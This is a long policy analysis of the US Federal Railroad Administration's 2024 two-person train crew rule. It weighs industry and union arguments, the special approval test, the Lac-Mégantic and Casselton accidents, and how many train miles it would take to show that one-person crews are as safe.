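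The calculation doesn't show what a crew rule would do, because it doesn't include an estimate of how much freight would leave the railways if trains had one person. A rough check suggests that nearly as much would still leave. Spread over the 1.29 trillion ton-miles in Burton's table, even the $1.97 billion saving comes to about 0.15 cents per ton-mile, while automation makes trucks 3.3 cents cheaper. The 0.15 cents is only an average, because crew costs per ton-mile vary. For almost all the freight that Burton moves to the road, the rail price is at least half a cent above the new truck price, so passing on the saving in conductors' wages would keep very little of it on the railways. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table, because it adds about 500 billion ton-miles to the highways, more than four times what the table takes off the railways.

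Stephens likewise argues that trucking companies gain far more by removing a truck's only driver than railroads gain by removing one of two people on a very long train. The truck argument is a case for letting railroads automate fully at some later date, and one-person crews would be a small step towards that.

The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. The same transport bill that would require two people on freight trains would also create the first federal framework for autonomous trucks. Ian Jefferies, the AAR's president, called this "hypocrisy". Legislators could meet the objection by holding trucks to the same standard as trains, but the bill's supporters have not done that.

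### Small railroads and better uses for the money

A railroad has a limited budget, so paying for a second crew member leaves less for track. The most persuasive example is the Madison Railroad in southern Indiana, which has five full-time staff and 41 miles of line. It has run one-person trains since 1978, one at a time and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Its general manager told the FRA's hearing that the proposed rule would force it to hire at least two more people, and that the money would come out of track and equipment. On this argument, the rule would make the railroad less safe overall.

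The short lines' association made the same case for the whole sector. Its president, Chuck Baker, criticized the proposal in a Railway Age article titled *‘Ill-Conceived, Ill-Timed, Unnecessary’*. The association told the FRA that about 420 of its members ran some kind of one-person train, while the agency had identified seven. It put the cost of fitting an alerter at about $20,000 per locomotive. The SBA Office of Advocacy supported the association in *Advocacy Recommends that the Federal Railroad Administration Revise and Republish its Regulatory* (2022), asking the FRA to redo its analysis of the effect on small businesses.

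The association extrapolated the figure of 420 from a survey of 696 railroads. Of the 280 that replied, 176 reported a one-person operation. The FRA objected that railroads with nothing at stake were less likely to reply. The two sides also meant different things by a one-person train. Of about 62 short lines that described such an operation in the comments, 54 had a second crew member following in a road vehicle. The FRA raised its own estimate from seven to 75, not counting operations that other exceptions covered, but the AAR's website still compares 420 with the earlier figure.

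The short lines won significant concessions in the final rule, which lets small railroads continue established one-person freight operations if they notify the FRA, install alerters and adopt certain operating rules. Madison's example was a good argument against the proposal, but not against the rule the FRA adopted.

The argument is less convincing for the large railroads, because nothing would require them to spend the savings on safety. In its filing, the AAR says only that the money could have gone to something "more productive", which could mean better track, lower prices or higher dividends. A railroad could strengthen the argument by committing the savings to named safety projects in an application for special approval.

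### Two attempts to bargain for one-person crews

The railroads have tried collective bargaining, the method they recommend for setting crew size. In July 2014 BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, reached a tentative agreement with a committee of the SMART-TD union that would have let engineers work alone on lines with positive train control (PTC). A "master conductor" would have supported trains from elsewhere. Union members voted the agreement down that September.

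Crew size came up again in the national bargaining round that began in late 2019. In December 2022, Congress imposed a settlement to prevent a strike, which left the two-person crew in place. Around the same time, BNSF told the FRA that it was still seeking one-person crews, with conductors on the ground, through collective bargaining.

The 2014 vote shows that bargaining can protect a crew minimum without a law, as the railroads say. But it also suggests that the workers thought the offer wasn't good enough, although the vote alone doesn't show whether they were worried about safety, pay or their jobs.

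### Moving the conductor to the ground

The industry's alternative is a ground-based conductor who would serve several trains in an area. The AAR says that conductors already do most of their work on the ground and that the ground-based job would offer a better home life.

Union Pacific calls this worker an expeditor and planned to introduce the role in four phases. The first was designed to be easy, on a double-track line beside a state highway with a conductor still on the train. The company told the FRA that it would end the pilot if the agency banned one-person crews from carrying hazardous materials, because the scheme depended on treating every train in an area alike. The FRA dropped the proposed ban, but Union Pacific had still not started the programme when the agency issued its final rule in April 2024. The following month, Vena said the company was not looking at one-person crews.

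Norfolk Southern went further, telling the FRA that PTC had already taken over the conductor's role in the cab, since the system delivers new instructions and makes the engineer confirm permission before entering a work zone. The company would put a second person on board where a train left PTC territory or if the system failed during the trip.

The FRA answered that an employee who serves several trains does not call out signals, watch for hazards along the track or notice the engineer getting drowsy. It accepted that ground staff could be part of an application for special approval, but not that they alone were an "identical safety substitute".

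How well the scheme would work depends partly on how often trains need help. The AAR calls unplanned events "rare". BLET replied that they delayed 531,000 trains, or one in four, in 2013, citing figures from the Class I railroads and Oliver Wyman. Not every delay needs a conductor, so fewer trains than that would probably need help. Still, a railroad would need many trucks. A trial that kept the onboard conductor at first, as Union Pacific proposed, would be a sensible way to find out how many.

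### The campaign against the rule and the Railway Safety Act

After the 2024 election the railroads asked the new administration to repeal the crew rule. The Association of American Railroads (2025) says the rule was the principal issue in its reply of 5 May 2025 to the Department of Transportation's request for suggestions on cutting regulation. A spokesperson told FreightWaves that railroads would still keep two people on some trains carrying hazardous materials, which seems inconsistent with the claim that no evidence favours a second person.

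The Brotherhood of Railroad Signalmen's *Labor Overview* (2025) counted 66 safety rules that the AAR wanted to change, and noted that no individual Class I railroad had formally petitioned to repeal or roll back such rules. Working through a trade association means that no company has to defend the request to its own crews and the towns along its lines.

In 2026 opponents of a fixed minimum crew turned to the Railway Safety Act. On 29 January a coalition of free-market groups, including Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform, sent the Competitive Enterprise Institute's letter *Keep Prescriptive Rail Mandates Out of Surface Transportation Legislation* (2026) to the leaders of the transport committees in both chambers. In March, 18 agricultural organisations sent their own letter to Congress. Farm groups and other shippers are useful allies for the railroads because they pay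 the freight bills, and they have often criticised the industry's prices.

Conservatives were divided on the measure. On 20 May the American Principles Project (2026) sent Congress a letter from conservatives who supported it and described their shock at the derailment in East Palestine. The Association of American Railroads (2026) responded to the committee's vote the next day by complaining that the package went well beyond the causes of that accident. The crew-size requirement did go beyond them, since the train had three people on board.

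The American Energy Alliance also led 24 organisations in a letter to President Trump in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Railway Safety Act would stand in the way of energy abundance*. Trump endorsed the act in May.

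## The case for allowing one person where equal safety is shown

The FRA's 2024 rule is a compromise between the fixed minimum that unions wanted and leaving crew size to the railroads. It requires two people on a train unless the railroad shows that one would be at least as safe or the train fits one of several exceptions. Its main attraction is that the required crew size can differ from line to line and change as equipment improves, so nobody has to decide now whether every train needs a second person.

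Luczak's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* reports that the FRA also wanted such a rule because, it said, railroads could otherwise start running one-person trains without assessing the risks or even telling the agency. The dispute over whether seven short lines or 420 were already running one-person trains shows how little the FRA knew about the practice.

### Two people by default

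The 2022 proposal did not define a "one-person train crew", which confused commenters. The Federal Railroad Administration now counts a train as having a one-person crew whenever only the engineer travels on it, even if other employees help from time to time. So a railroad can't meet the two-person requirement by sending the conductor along the road in a truck.

Some trains are exempt altogether, including remote-controlled trains, tourist trains on isolated track, empty passenger trains, and urban rapid transit that shares track with ordinary trains but runs at different times. A passenger service that already ran with one person could continue if the FRA had approved its emergency plan. Freight trains loading at mines are exempt only on track temporarily closed off from the network.

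The FRA had also planned to make railroads petition before automating a train. It dropped the idea because an automated train that didn't meet other safety rules would need a waiver or other approval anyway.

### Giving notice or asking permission

For other freight trains, the procedure depends on the size of the railroad, its cargo and how long it has run one-person trains.

| One-person operation | What the railroad must file | Must it wait for FRA approval? | Must it report every year? |
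|---|---|---|---|
| Class II or III freight, at least two years old on 10 June 2024, with any cargo | A notice with up to five years of accident data | No | No |
| Other Class II or III freight, without the listed hazardous cargo | A notice before it starts | No | No |
| Work trains up to 4,000 tons, helper locomotives, locomotives running without cars | Nothing | No | No |
| Other freight, including ordinary Class I trains | A petition with a risk assessment | Yes | Yes |

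"Hazardous cargo" here covers only trains with 20 or more loaded tank cars of certain dangerous materials, trains that meet a separate federal definition of "high-hazard flammable", and trains with even one carload of material on a federal security list. A small railroad could start running 19 tank cars of a flammable liquid with one person after giving notice, but would need permission for 20. Any threshold produces oddities like this, but this one gives railroads a reason to split their trains.

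In its notice, the railroad must describe the places the line passes through, its steep gradients and road crossings, the top speed, the lone operator's usual hours, and other traffic on the same or adjacent track. A railroad claiming that its operation is at least two years old must prove it with business records.

Every one-person operation in the table must also follow certain operating rules. The railroad has to plan for six situations:

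- a release of hazardous material
- an accident
- a derailment
- a disabled train
- an emergency responder's request to clear a crossing
- the illness or injury of the lone crew member

For each one, the plan must say who does what and how quickly help should arrive. A dispatcher must confirm that the train has stopped before radioing a binding instruction. The operator must usually contact someone before entering a tunnel or any other place where the radio might fail, and the railroad needs a procedure for starting a search if it loses contact. Established operations had until June 2026 to install the alerter the rule requires.

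### Why the test became "as safe or safer"

Under the 2022 proposal, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) would have asked whether a one-person operation was "consistent with railroad safety". The final rule requires it to be "as safe or safer" than a two-person operation. The FRA said the new wording would let each railroad compare its plan more clearly with a two-person baseline.

The old wording didn't give officials a level of safety to compare against. One official might have approved a slightly riskier train because it still seemed safe enough, while another might have refused a train no riskier than the one it replaced. The new test would rule out both decisions. It is stricter for a railroad whose two-person trains are very safe, because even a small increase in risk would fail, but it could be more lenient for a railroad with a poor record, which is easier to match.

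At the same time, the FRA relaxed its requirements for how railroads assess risk. It had proposed requiring quantitative assessments, but the final rule also accepts qualitative ones or a mixture of the two. A railroad can propose its own method, which the FRA may approve after taking public comments.

### How a railroad would apply

Suppose a regional railroad runs a train of 25 ethanol tank cars with a two-person crew, 60 miles out and 60 back, 250 days a year. The railroad wants to take the conductor off. It has never run this train with one person, and 25 cars is over the threshold, so it needs special approval.

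The railroad would include in its petition everything in a notice, plus five years of accident data from the two-person operation and the operating rules for the one-person train. It would also describe any technology that takes over the conductor's tasks and state whether it will limit the engineer's hours.

The main part of the petition is the risk assessment. The railroad first lists every task involved in preparing the train, running it and making it safe after a stop, and assigns each one to the engineer, another employee or a piece of equipment. For instance, yard staff might test the brakes before departure, while a conductor in a truck sets the hand brakes after an unplanned stop.

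The railroad then looks for hazards that running with one person would create or change. One is a runaway on a hill after an unplanned stop. Say the railroad estimates (these figures are invented) one runaway in 2,000 years with two people and one in 500 years with an engineer alone. It adds the truck and an automatic parking brake, and the estimate falls to one in 2,500 years. It also has to consider how severe an accident would be. If the engineer is hurt, for example, firefighters may take longer to find out what is in the tank cars.

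Finally, the railroad submits a plan and timetable for its safeguards, covering what happens when equipment fails as well as when it works. It must also state, with evidence, that the one-person train would be at least as safe as a two-person train.

The FRA puts the petition in a public docket, publishes a notice, takes comments for up to 60 days and can hold a hearing. It normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition, but if it misses that date, the petition stays pending. The railroad can't start while the petition is pending. The FRA can attach conditions to an approval, such as a maximum time for the truck to reach the train, and can later reopen the case.

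After approval, the railroad needs new permission for any change that could affect the operation's safety. By 31 March each year it must report the previous year's accidents, injuries, rule violations and unexpected losses of radio contact, along with hours worked and miles run. The FRA replies by 30 September and can reconsider its approval if the report suggests the train no longer meets the standard.

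The FRA could learn very little about this railroad's safety from accident counts. Its train covers 30,000 miles a year, or 150,000 in five years. The FRA puts the national rate of accidents caused by human factors at 1.34 per million train miles in 2022. At that rate, this train would have about 0.2 such accidents in five years. If accidents happen independently, the chance of having none is about 82 percent, and it would still be 67 percent if running with one person doubled the rate. So a clean record before or after the change is weak evidence that the train is safe. The other events in the annual report are more useful because some of them, such as lost radio contact, probably happen more often.

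### Can anyone pass the test?

The AAR's complaint that special approval is "illusory" has some support in the trade press. Vantuono writes in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that the rule makes it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to run one-person trains.

Whether they are right depends partly on what the FRA compares a one-person train with. If the ethanol railroad installs its automatic parking brake, its one-person train might well be safer than the two-person train it runs today. But it would almost certainly be less safe than a two-person train with the same brake, unless the second person distracts the engineer more than they help. If the FRA required the second comparison, hardly any railroad could show equal safety.

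The rule doesn't directly specify the baseline for judging a one-person train, but its wording favours comparison with today's two-person train. The railroad has to supply accident data from its existing two-person operation, and the assessment counts the new safeguards in favour of the one-person train. On that reading, a railroad can pass the assessment by spending part of what it saves in wages on better equipment.

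The test also lets a railroad offset a small increase in one danger with a larger reduction in another, because the mitigation plan has to reduce the overall risk. But in the six situations that the operating rules must cover, the railroad's response has to be as safe as a two-person crew's, so better collision protection would not make up for leaving an ambulance waiting at a blocked crossing.

The cost of paperwork is unlikely to stop a large railroad from petitioning for smaller crews. The FRA estimated that risk assessments and petitions from all Class I railroads would cost about $561,000 over ten years, far less than the industry expects to save with smaller crews.

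The railroads also weakened their own complaint when, as Luczak reports, they told the appeals court that the evidence showed one-person crews to be "just as safe as" two-person crews. If so, they should be able to prove it for at least one low-risk line. If they object that evidence from short, slow lines is of little use for judging a long freight train in the mountains, that is a good reason to require evidence for the mountain line.

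A better objection is that the standard gives officials too much discretion. The rule sets no level of confidence that the evidence must reach, and a railroad may describe its risks in words rather than numbers. The FRA could refuse nearly every petition if its officials disliked small crews, or approve a train on weak evidence if they favoured them, and claim in either case to be applying the same test.

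### Operations that never take the test

Some people may object that the rule is too lenient on existing one-person trains. For example, two small railroads might both haul ethanol in one-person trains of 25 tank cars, one having started in May 2022 and the other in July 2022. The first could continue after notifying the FRA and adopting the operating rules, while the second would have to file a full petition with a risk assessment, even though no difference in safety between the two trains explains this.

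Three reasons support some leniency. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) considers smaller railroads generally simpler to run than large ones. Ending an established operation would force a small company to hire people it may not be able to afford. An existing train also has some record that the FRA can inspect, but two years without an accident is even weaker evidence of safety than five years on the ethanol line would be.

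The exemption is easy to defend for a slow grain train but much harder for dangerous cargo. It allows an established operation to carry hazardous materials that a new one could carry only after justifying it. Established operations also don't have to file annual reports or get changes approved, because those requirements apply only to operations with special approval.

The FRA could have asked for the missing proof without stopping any trains, as it did for one-person operations that were less than two years old and needed special approval. Those operations could keep running if they notified the agency in June 2024, petitioned by 7 August and dealt with any hazards the FRA found. The same arrangement, with a longer deadline, would have worked for older operations with hazardous cargo.

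Short lines complained that the exemption was too narrow. As Luczak describes their case, a railroad with an established one-person train might later have to carry hazardous materials for the first time, and would then need to petition. That is inconvenient, but a new dangerous cargo is a good reason to review the risks, because a record built on grain trains does not cover tank car leaks.

### Two petitions, and a long wait

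At least two railroads have applied to start one-person operations since the rule took effect in June 2024. First Coast Railroad asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) on 8 May 2025 for permission to run one-person trains on its Fernandina and Kingsland subdivisions, according to the FRA's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026). Georgia Central Railway made the same request for its Macon and Savannah subdivisions on 7 November, according to a second FRA notice (2026). There may be other applications, particularly from the newer operations that had to petition by August 2024.

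The FRA published both notices on 14 April 2026. By then First Coast had been waiting 341 days and Georgia Central 158, so both petitions had passed the usual 120-day limit before the agency asked for comments. When it issued the rule, the FRA said it did not expect the approval procedure to delay any operation, because a railroad would need about as long to plan the change, but that expectation now looks optimistic. The agency asked for comments within 30 days instead of the 60 in the rule, though it said it would consider late ones where practicable.

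The FRA had not decided either petition when the comment period closed on 14 May 2026. Until it rules, the petitions do not show whether the test is workable, as the agency claims, or impossible to pass, as the railroads claim. Class I railroads have had little reason to try to pass it, since their labour agreements still require two people.

Both short lines want to move the conductor into a road vehicle that follows the train. The Transportation Trades Department says in *FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad’s Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026) and its companion letter on Georgia Central, *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), that both risk assessments promise in identical words that the conductor "will remain in close proximity to the train". The shared wording may only mean that the railroads have the same plan, but the rule calls for an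 assessment of a particular line, and how quickly a truck can reach a train depends heavily on the local roads.

In *Serious concerns raised as two short lines petition*, SMART-TD asks how close the conductor must be, how an inspector would check, and what happens if the conductor gets stuck in traffic. These are good questions, and the FRA could answer them by setting a maximum response time as a condition of approval. The union also asks how crews would receive binding instructions from dispatchers, which the rule partly covers by requiring the train to stop first. Another of its concerns is how a conductor would use the railroad radio safely while driving, which the rule does not explain.

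The Transportation Trades Department doubts that the railroads would gain any efficiency if the conductor has to stay near the train. This is one of its weaker objections, because the test is about safety and the railroads can judge for themselves whether the change pays. Its point that an alerter can't call for help is stronger. It also points out that although neither railroad plans to carry hazardous materials on its one-person trains, other trains on the same lines do carry them, and a one-person train could collide with one of those.

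The rule lets a small railroad start a one-person train by giving notice if the train carries none of the listed hazardous cargo. These two railroads promised to avoid hazardous cargo but still asked for special approval, and the FRA did not explain why in its notices. If they could have used the simpler procedure, their petitions will show less about how the FRA treats the difficult cases that special approval was designed for.

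### Attempts to change the rule

The AAR asked for the crew rule's withdrawal at a good time, in May 2025. The FRA was under orders to remove ten regulations for every new one and had 57 deregulatory efforts under way that June, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). But Trains quotes the association as saying it had not requested most of the 57 changes.

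The Federal Railroad Administration had not amended the crew rule by mid-August 2026. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Train Crew Choice Act in September 2025, which would repeal the rule (Progressive Railroading, *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule*, 2025).

Changes to other rules could still affect one-person trains. Lawmakers have urged the FRA to keep its certification requirements for dispatchers and signal workers, according to Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*. A lone engineer depends more on the dispatcher than a two-person crew does, so weaker dispatcher standards could undermine a safeguard that the crew rule relies on.

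The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has also used a similar approval procedure to loosen its safety rules for bridge workers. *Repealing Outdated Railroad Workplace Safety Requirements and Making Other Improvements* lets a company protect these workers in a new way if the FRA agrees, after public notice, that the new way is at least as safe. This procedure gives companies an alternative to detailed federal requirements that already existed, whereas the procedure for train crews was introduced in 2024 together with the first federal minimum crew size.

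## What accidents and accident statistics show about crew size

The "as safe or safer" test works only if someone can compare the safety of one-person and two-person trains. American regulators began making that comparison after two oil train accidents in 2013. In Quebec, a lone engineer left a train that later ran away. In North Dakota, a larger crew helped contain a fire. The FRA has interpreted each accident in two opposite ways.

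### The runaway at Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone stopped a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) train of 72 loaded oil tank cars at Nantes, Quebec. He left it on the main track, on a slope running down to the town of Lac-Mégantic, seven miles away. A colleague was to collect it in the morning. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs what followed.

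Air brakes leak, so they need a running locomotive to keep up the pressure, while hand brakes are mechanical and keep holding after the engine stops. MMA's rules therefore required the hand brakes alone to hold a parked train. An engineer had to check this by releasing all the air brakes and seeing whether the train stayed put. This engineer set seven hand brakes but left the locomotives' air brakes on during the check. The train didn't move, so he considered the test passed. The Board later calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied about 48,600, and the locomotives' air brakes supplied the rest.

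The lead locomotive had been smoking badly. The engineer and a dispatcher in Maine agreed to leave it running and deal with it in the morning. The taxi driver who picked up the engineer noticed oil landing on the windshield and asked whether the locomotive should be left like that. Soon after they drove off, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the engine down, in line with the railway's instructions. MMA sent a track foreman who had no background in running locomotives, and nobody started another engine. Air leaked from the brakes for about an hour, until the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour, 63 tank cars derailed in the centre of town, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people.

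Whether a second crew member would have prevented this accident depends partly on whether the engineer could have secured the train alone. In the Board's tests, one person could shut down four locomotives and set seven hand brakes in 9 minutes 20 seconds, or 18 hand brakes in 17 minutes 20 seconds. The Board estimated that holding the train without any air brakes would have required 18 to 26 hand brakes. The engineer could therefore have set enough brakes alone in perhaps another ten minutes.

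A colleague who knew the company's rules might not have helped much either. MMA's chart required at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length, and nine would not have held it. The Board thought the engineer probably wouldn't have seen the need for more brakes even with someone beside him, because he did the brake check wrongly. Other MMA engineers made the same mistake.

Some of the evidence favors two-person crews. The Board's survey of MMA trains found that lone engineers sometimes set fewer hand brakes than the chart required, and that two-person crews met the minimum more consistently. A conductor might also have objected to the smoke, and a qualified colleague's objection would have carried more weight than a taxi driver's.

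The Board said it could not conclude whether one-person operation had contributed to the accident. It put this statement under "other findings" and left crew size out of its 18 findings on causes. Both sides have sometimes treated the statement as more than a verdict of "not known". According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing*, the rule it proposed in 2016, some people in the industry say the accident had nothing to do with crew size, which the Board did not find.

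### How Canada came to allow it

The Board was much more definite about how MMA had removed the conductor. Only two federally regulated Canadian railways had ever run one-person trains. The first, the Quebec North Shore and Labrador, started in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. Investigators found that one-person operation had contributed, because the railway had not properly analysed the change or put effective safeguards in place. The railway resumed one-person operation in 1997 under 69 conditions, including devices to warn of other trains nearby and at least 120 hours of training for engineers.

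MMA asked about one-person trains in 2003, and Transport Canada, the government department that regulates railways, referred it to those conditions. The company considered them unattainable and dropped the idea. In 2008 the department approved a general revision of the railway operating rules drafted by the industry's association. One new clause let a lone crew member carry out instructions written for two. After that, a railway no longer needed an exemption to run one-person trains, and MMA revived its plan in 2009.

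Transport Canada's Quebec office had doubts about MMA throughout, but it had little power to act on them. In February 2012 the department told MMA that it did not issue approvals for one-person operations, and that the company needed only to follow the existing rules. In April MMA renegotiated its labour agreement to allow one-person crews, and in July it began running one-person trains between Farnham and Lac-Mégantic. The department finished its guide to judging such plans eight months later, in March 2013.

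MMA's risk assessment listed 16 risks. It left out the risk of one person securing a train at the end of a shift because written rules already covered that task. The company planned about four hours of training, but several engineers, including the one at Nantes, instead got a short briefing in a manager's office.

This evidence supports the FRA's special approval procedure better than it supports a fixed minimum. The Board wrote that experience abroad shows one-person trains can run safely when a railway identifies the risks and reliably deals with them. It also warned that, without rules or a duty to get plans approved, such trains may run without all the defences they need. At MMA, the labour agreement was the last formal obstacle to one-person trains, and removing it required no evidence about safety, which weakens the argument for leaving crew size to bargaining.

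### Canada's response

Later that July, the minister issued an emergency directive while acknowledging that the cause "remains unknown at this time" (Transport Canada, 2013). The directive required at least two qualified people on any train hauling loaded tank cars of dangerous goods on main track or sidings. It also banned leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was attached to such cars.

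The Board published its report in August 2014, more than a year later. By then the department had already renewed the policy, issuing a new directive on 1 January 2014 for companies outside the main industry association (The Canadian Press, 2014). So Canada restored the second crew member because of the size of the disaster, before anyone knew whether one would have made a difference. The ban on unattended trains was easier to justify from the facts already known.

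MMA went back to two-person crews in Canada. The FRA complained that the company did not automatically do the same on its American lines, where no rule required it.

### Casselton

On 30 December 2013 part of a BNSF grain train derailed near Casselton, North Dakota, probably because of a broken axle, and one car ended up across the neighbouring track. Less than two minutes later an oil train hit it. About 475,000 gallons of crude spilled and burned, and some 1,500 people left their homes, but nobody was hurt.

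The grain train carried an engineer, a conductor and a student engineer. The local assistant fire chief asked them to pull the undamaged tank cars away from the fire. The engineer and the student went to a locomotive at the rear of the oil train, while the conductor and a BNSF supervisor uncoupled about 50 cars at a road crossing. The crew then pulled those cars about a quarter mile clear. Forty-five minutes later the student borrowed the assistant chief's protective clothing, walked to within ten car lengths of the fire and uncoupled about 20 more.

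The oil train's two crew members also helped each other. The engineer warned the conductor to brace for the collision. The conductor saw the fire first, and flames engulfed the locomotive about a minute after they climbed out.

The FRA doubted that anyone would have tried to move the tank cars if the grain train had carried only one person. That may be right, and Casselton is good evidence that extra people are useful after an accident. It is weaker evidence for requiring at least two crew members. The grain train had three people on board, and the third did the most dangerous part of the work. If each train had carried only an engineer, two engineers and a supervisor would still have been at the scene. They might have moved the cars more slowly, or not at all. No crew of any size could have stopped the oil train in time.

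### One record, two conclusions

In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration used both accidents to support a two-person rule. It accepted that nobody could prove a second person would have prevented the Lac-Mégantic accident, but called it "distinctly possible". Its best argument, which the Canadian Board had not developed, was that a lone engineer had to park the whole train where it would not block a road crossing. Two people could more easily have split the train and left each part on a gentler slope. This is plausible, but MMA normally parked trains at Nantes, and the engineer had worked with a conductor on about 40 of his previous 60 trips on that train.

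The Federal Railroad Administration also admitted in the proposal that it had no information suggesting that a second crew member could have prevented any past accident involving a one-person crew.

In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration withdrew its proposed crew-size rule, writing that its accident data "does not establish that one-person operations are less safe", as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit later quoted it. The agency withdrew the rule although, by its own count, about 1,545 of the nearly 1,600 comments supported some kind of crew requirement.

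The 2019 statement doesn't contradict the FRA's admission in 2016 that it couldn't tell which crew size was safer. The agency had changed its view of what to do when it doesn't know, a question that later went to the courts. Lac-Mégantic was also a weaker reason for a crew rule by 2019, because the FRA had issued a separate rule in 2015 on securing unattended trains with dangerous cargo.

In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration argued that a runaway caused by a two-person crew setting too few hand brakes would not disprove the need for the second person. That is fair, since no safeguard works every time. By the same reasoning, a single runaway under a lone engineer doesn't show that one person is too few. Any further conclusion requires counting accidents under both crew sizes.

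### Why the national trends don't help

The FRA's 2024 rule reports that accidents caused by human factors rose 41 percent, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. The agency offered this increase as a reason for caution, and the figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

Almost all main-line freight trains had two people on board in both years. If one-person trains accounted for 1 percent of all train miles by 2022 (a guess) and nothing else had changed, their accident rate would have to be about 42 times the 2013 average to produce the whole increase, so something else must explain most of it. One possible cause is train length, which the FRA says has grown substantially. Longer trains move the same freight in fewer train miles, so accidents per train mile can rise even if accidents per ton of freight do not.

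The rate also covers every kind of human error. In 2022, the FRA attributed only 0.07 main-track accidents per million train miles to how crews handled or assembled the train. That was up from 0.04 in 2013, but the numbers are small and fluctuate from year to year.

The industry prefers other figures. In Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*, the AAR's president cited a 27 percent fall in the overall train accident rate since 2000 and a 63 percent fall in the employee casualty rate. Both sets of numbers can be right, since the FRA's start in 2013 and cover human error, while the AAR's start in 2000 and cover all causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Safety Issues in the 119th Congress* (2025) describes decades of improvement followed by a decline in some indicators from the late 2010s. In 2024, railroad injuries were the third-lowest in 20 years,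 but deaths were the second-highest. These trends can support different arguments about rail safety, but none of them separates one-person trains from two-person trains.

### What the industry's comparisons can and can't do

The Oliver Wyman study behind the FRA's 2019 decision found no concrete evidence for a second crew member, but hardly any evidence existed. That shortage would have limited any study of this kind, and it matters more than who paid for this one.

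*The Safety Impact of Technology and Crew Size* (Dierker, 2022), a report from an infrastructure think tank, compares accident data with crew levels and the adoption of new technology over time. Crews shrank while equipment improved, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, as in the industry's argument from falling derailments. The comparison also provides little evidence about going from two crew members to one, since the national figures mostly cover the move from five to two.

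Another approach is to compare countries, because railways in Europe, Australia and New Zealand already run one-person trains. But the Canadian Board noted that many countries used new technology to reduce the added risk, so a foreign comparison reflects the effects of both the smaller crew and the technology. It can show that one-person trains are workable, but not what would happen if an American railroad removed the conductor and changed nothing else.

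A third approach is to compare American short lines that use one-person crews with other railroads. These lines are often slow and simple, and many send a second worker along in a truck. Railroads also choose where to use one-person crews, and a sensible company will start with its easiest line. The comparison therefore makes one-person crews look safer than they would be elsewhere.

Investigators' case files have the opposite problem, because when a conductor catches an engineer's error, there is no accident to investigate. The Association of American Railroads points out that the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated many accidents in which both members of a two-person crew made mistakes. Those accidents show that a second person does not guarantee safety, but they don't show how often one prevents an accident. A second person can also add to the harm, by distracting the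 engineer or by being hurt in a crash. The FRA thought such cases were very rare, but it had no figures for them either.

### The missing box on the accident form

Much of this ignorance was avoidable. Railroads must report serious accidents to the FRA on a standard form, but for years the form had no box for the number of people in the controlling cab. The agency conceded in 2016 that neither its accident reports nor its investigations generally addressed crew size. That year, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FRA add the number to the form.

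Railroads now have to state in accident reports how long the train was and how many crew members were aboard the controlling locomotive. Congress ordered this change in November 2021, in a provision reproduced in the U.S. Code. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident/Incident Reporting and Recordkeeping* (2025) describes the reporting as a special study projected to last four years, so it could end before many one-person trains are running.

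One weakness of the new box is that it counts only the people on the locomotive, not everyone on the train. A passenger train with an engineer in front and a conductor in the coaches would show up as "one". So would a freight train whose conductor was riding further back, which the 2024 rule allows.

The bigger weakness is that the form covers only trains that had accidents. To calculate accident rates, the FRA also needs to know how many miles one-person and two-person trains ran. Only railroads with special approval have to report their mileage, but small railroads that merely gave notice run most of the known one-person trains.

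### How many miles it would take

Even with perfect records, accident rates would be hard to estimate because train accidents are rare. If accidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). For a railroad that has run *n* miles without an accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5 percent. This happens when *rn* is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

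MMA's case shows how little can be inferred from an accident-free record. Two freight trains a day ran on its 125.6-mile line between Lac-Mégantic and the Farnham area. If every train had carried a lone engineer for the whole year before the disaster, they would have covered about 92,000 miles. The true figure was lower because some trains still had conductors. With no accidents in 92,000 miles, the upper bound on the accident rate would be about 33 per million miles, or 24 times the American human-factor rate for 2022. Even if MMA's trains had accidents at ten times that American rate, they would have had a 29 percent chance of a year without one.

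MMA offered its earlier experience with one-person trains as reassurance, and Transport Canada had no way to show how little that experience proved. The engineer's own experience misled him in a similar way. He had left trains at Nantes with too few hand brakes applied before, without incident, because a locomotive had always kept running.

The 2022 accident rate of 1.34 per million miles can serve as an illustrative baseline. To show with 95 percent confidence that one-person trains are no worse, a railroad would need to run them about 2.2 million miles (3 divided by 1.34) without an accident. The ethanol train in the earlier example runs 30,000 miles a year, so it would need about 75 years.

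This standard is also unfair to the railroad. One-person trains exactly as safe as the baseline would average three accidents in 2.2 million miles, so they would fail 95 percent of the time. A fairer test would allow some accidents and fail the trains only if there were clearly too many. (A non-inferiority test does this with a margin fixed in advance.) The table shows roughly how far one-person trains would have to run for an accident count to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase in risk, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

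| True increase in the accident rate | Accidents expected at the baseline rate | Train miles needed | Years needed at 940,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10 | 7.5 million | 8 |
| 50 percent | 30 | 22 million | 24 |
| 25 percent | 110 | 80 million | 85 |
| 10 percent | 640 | 480 million | 510 |

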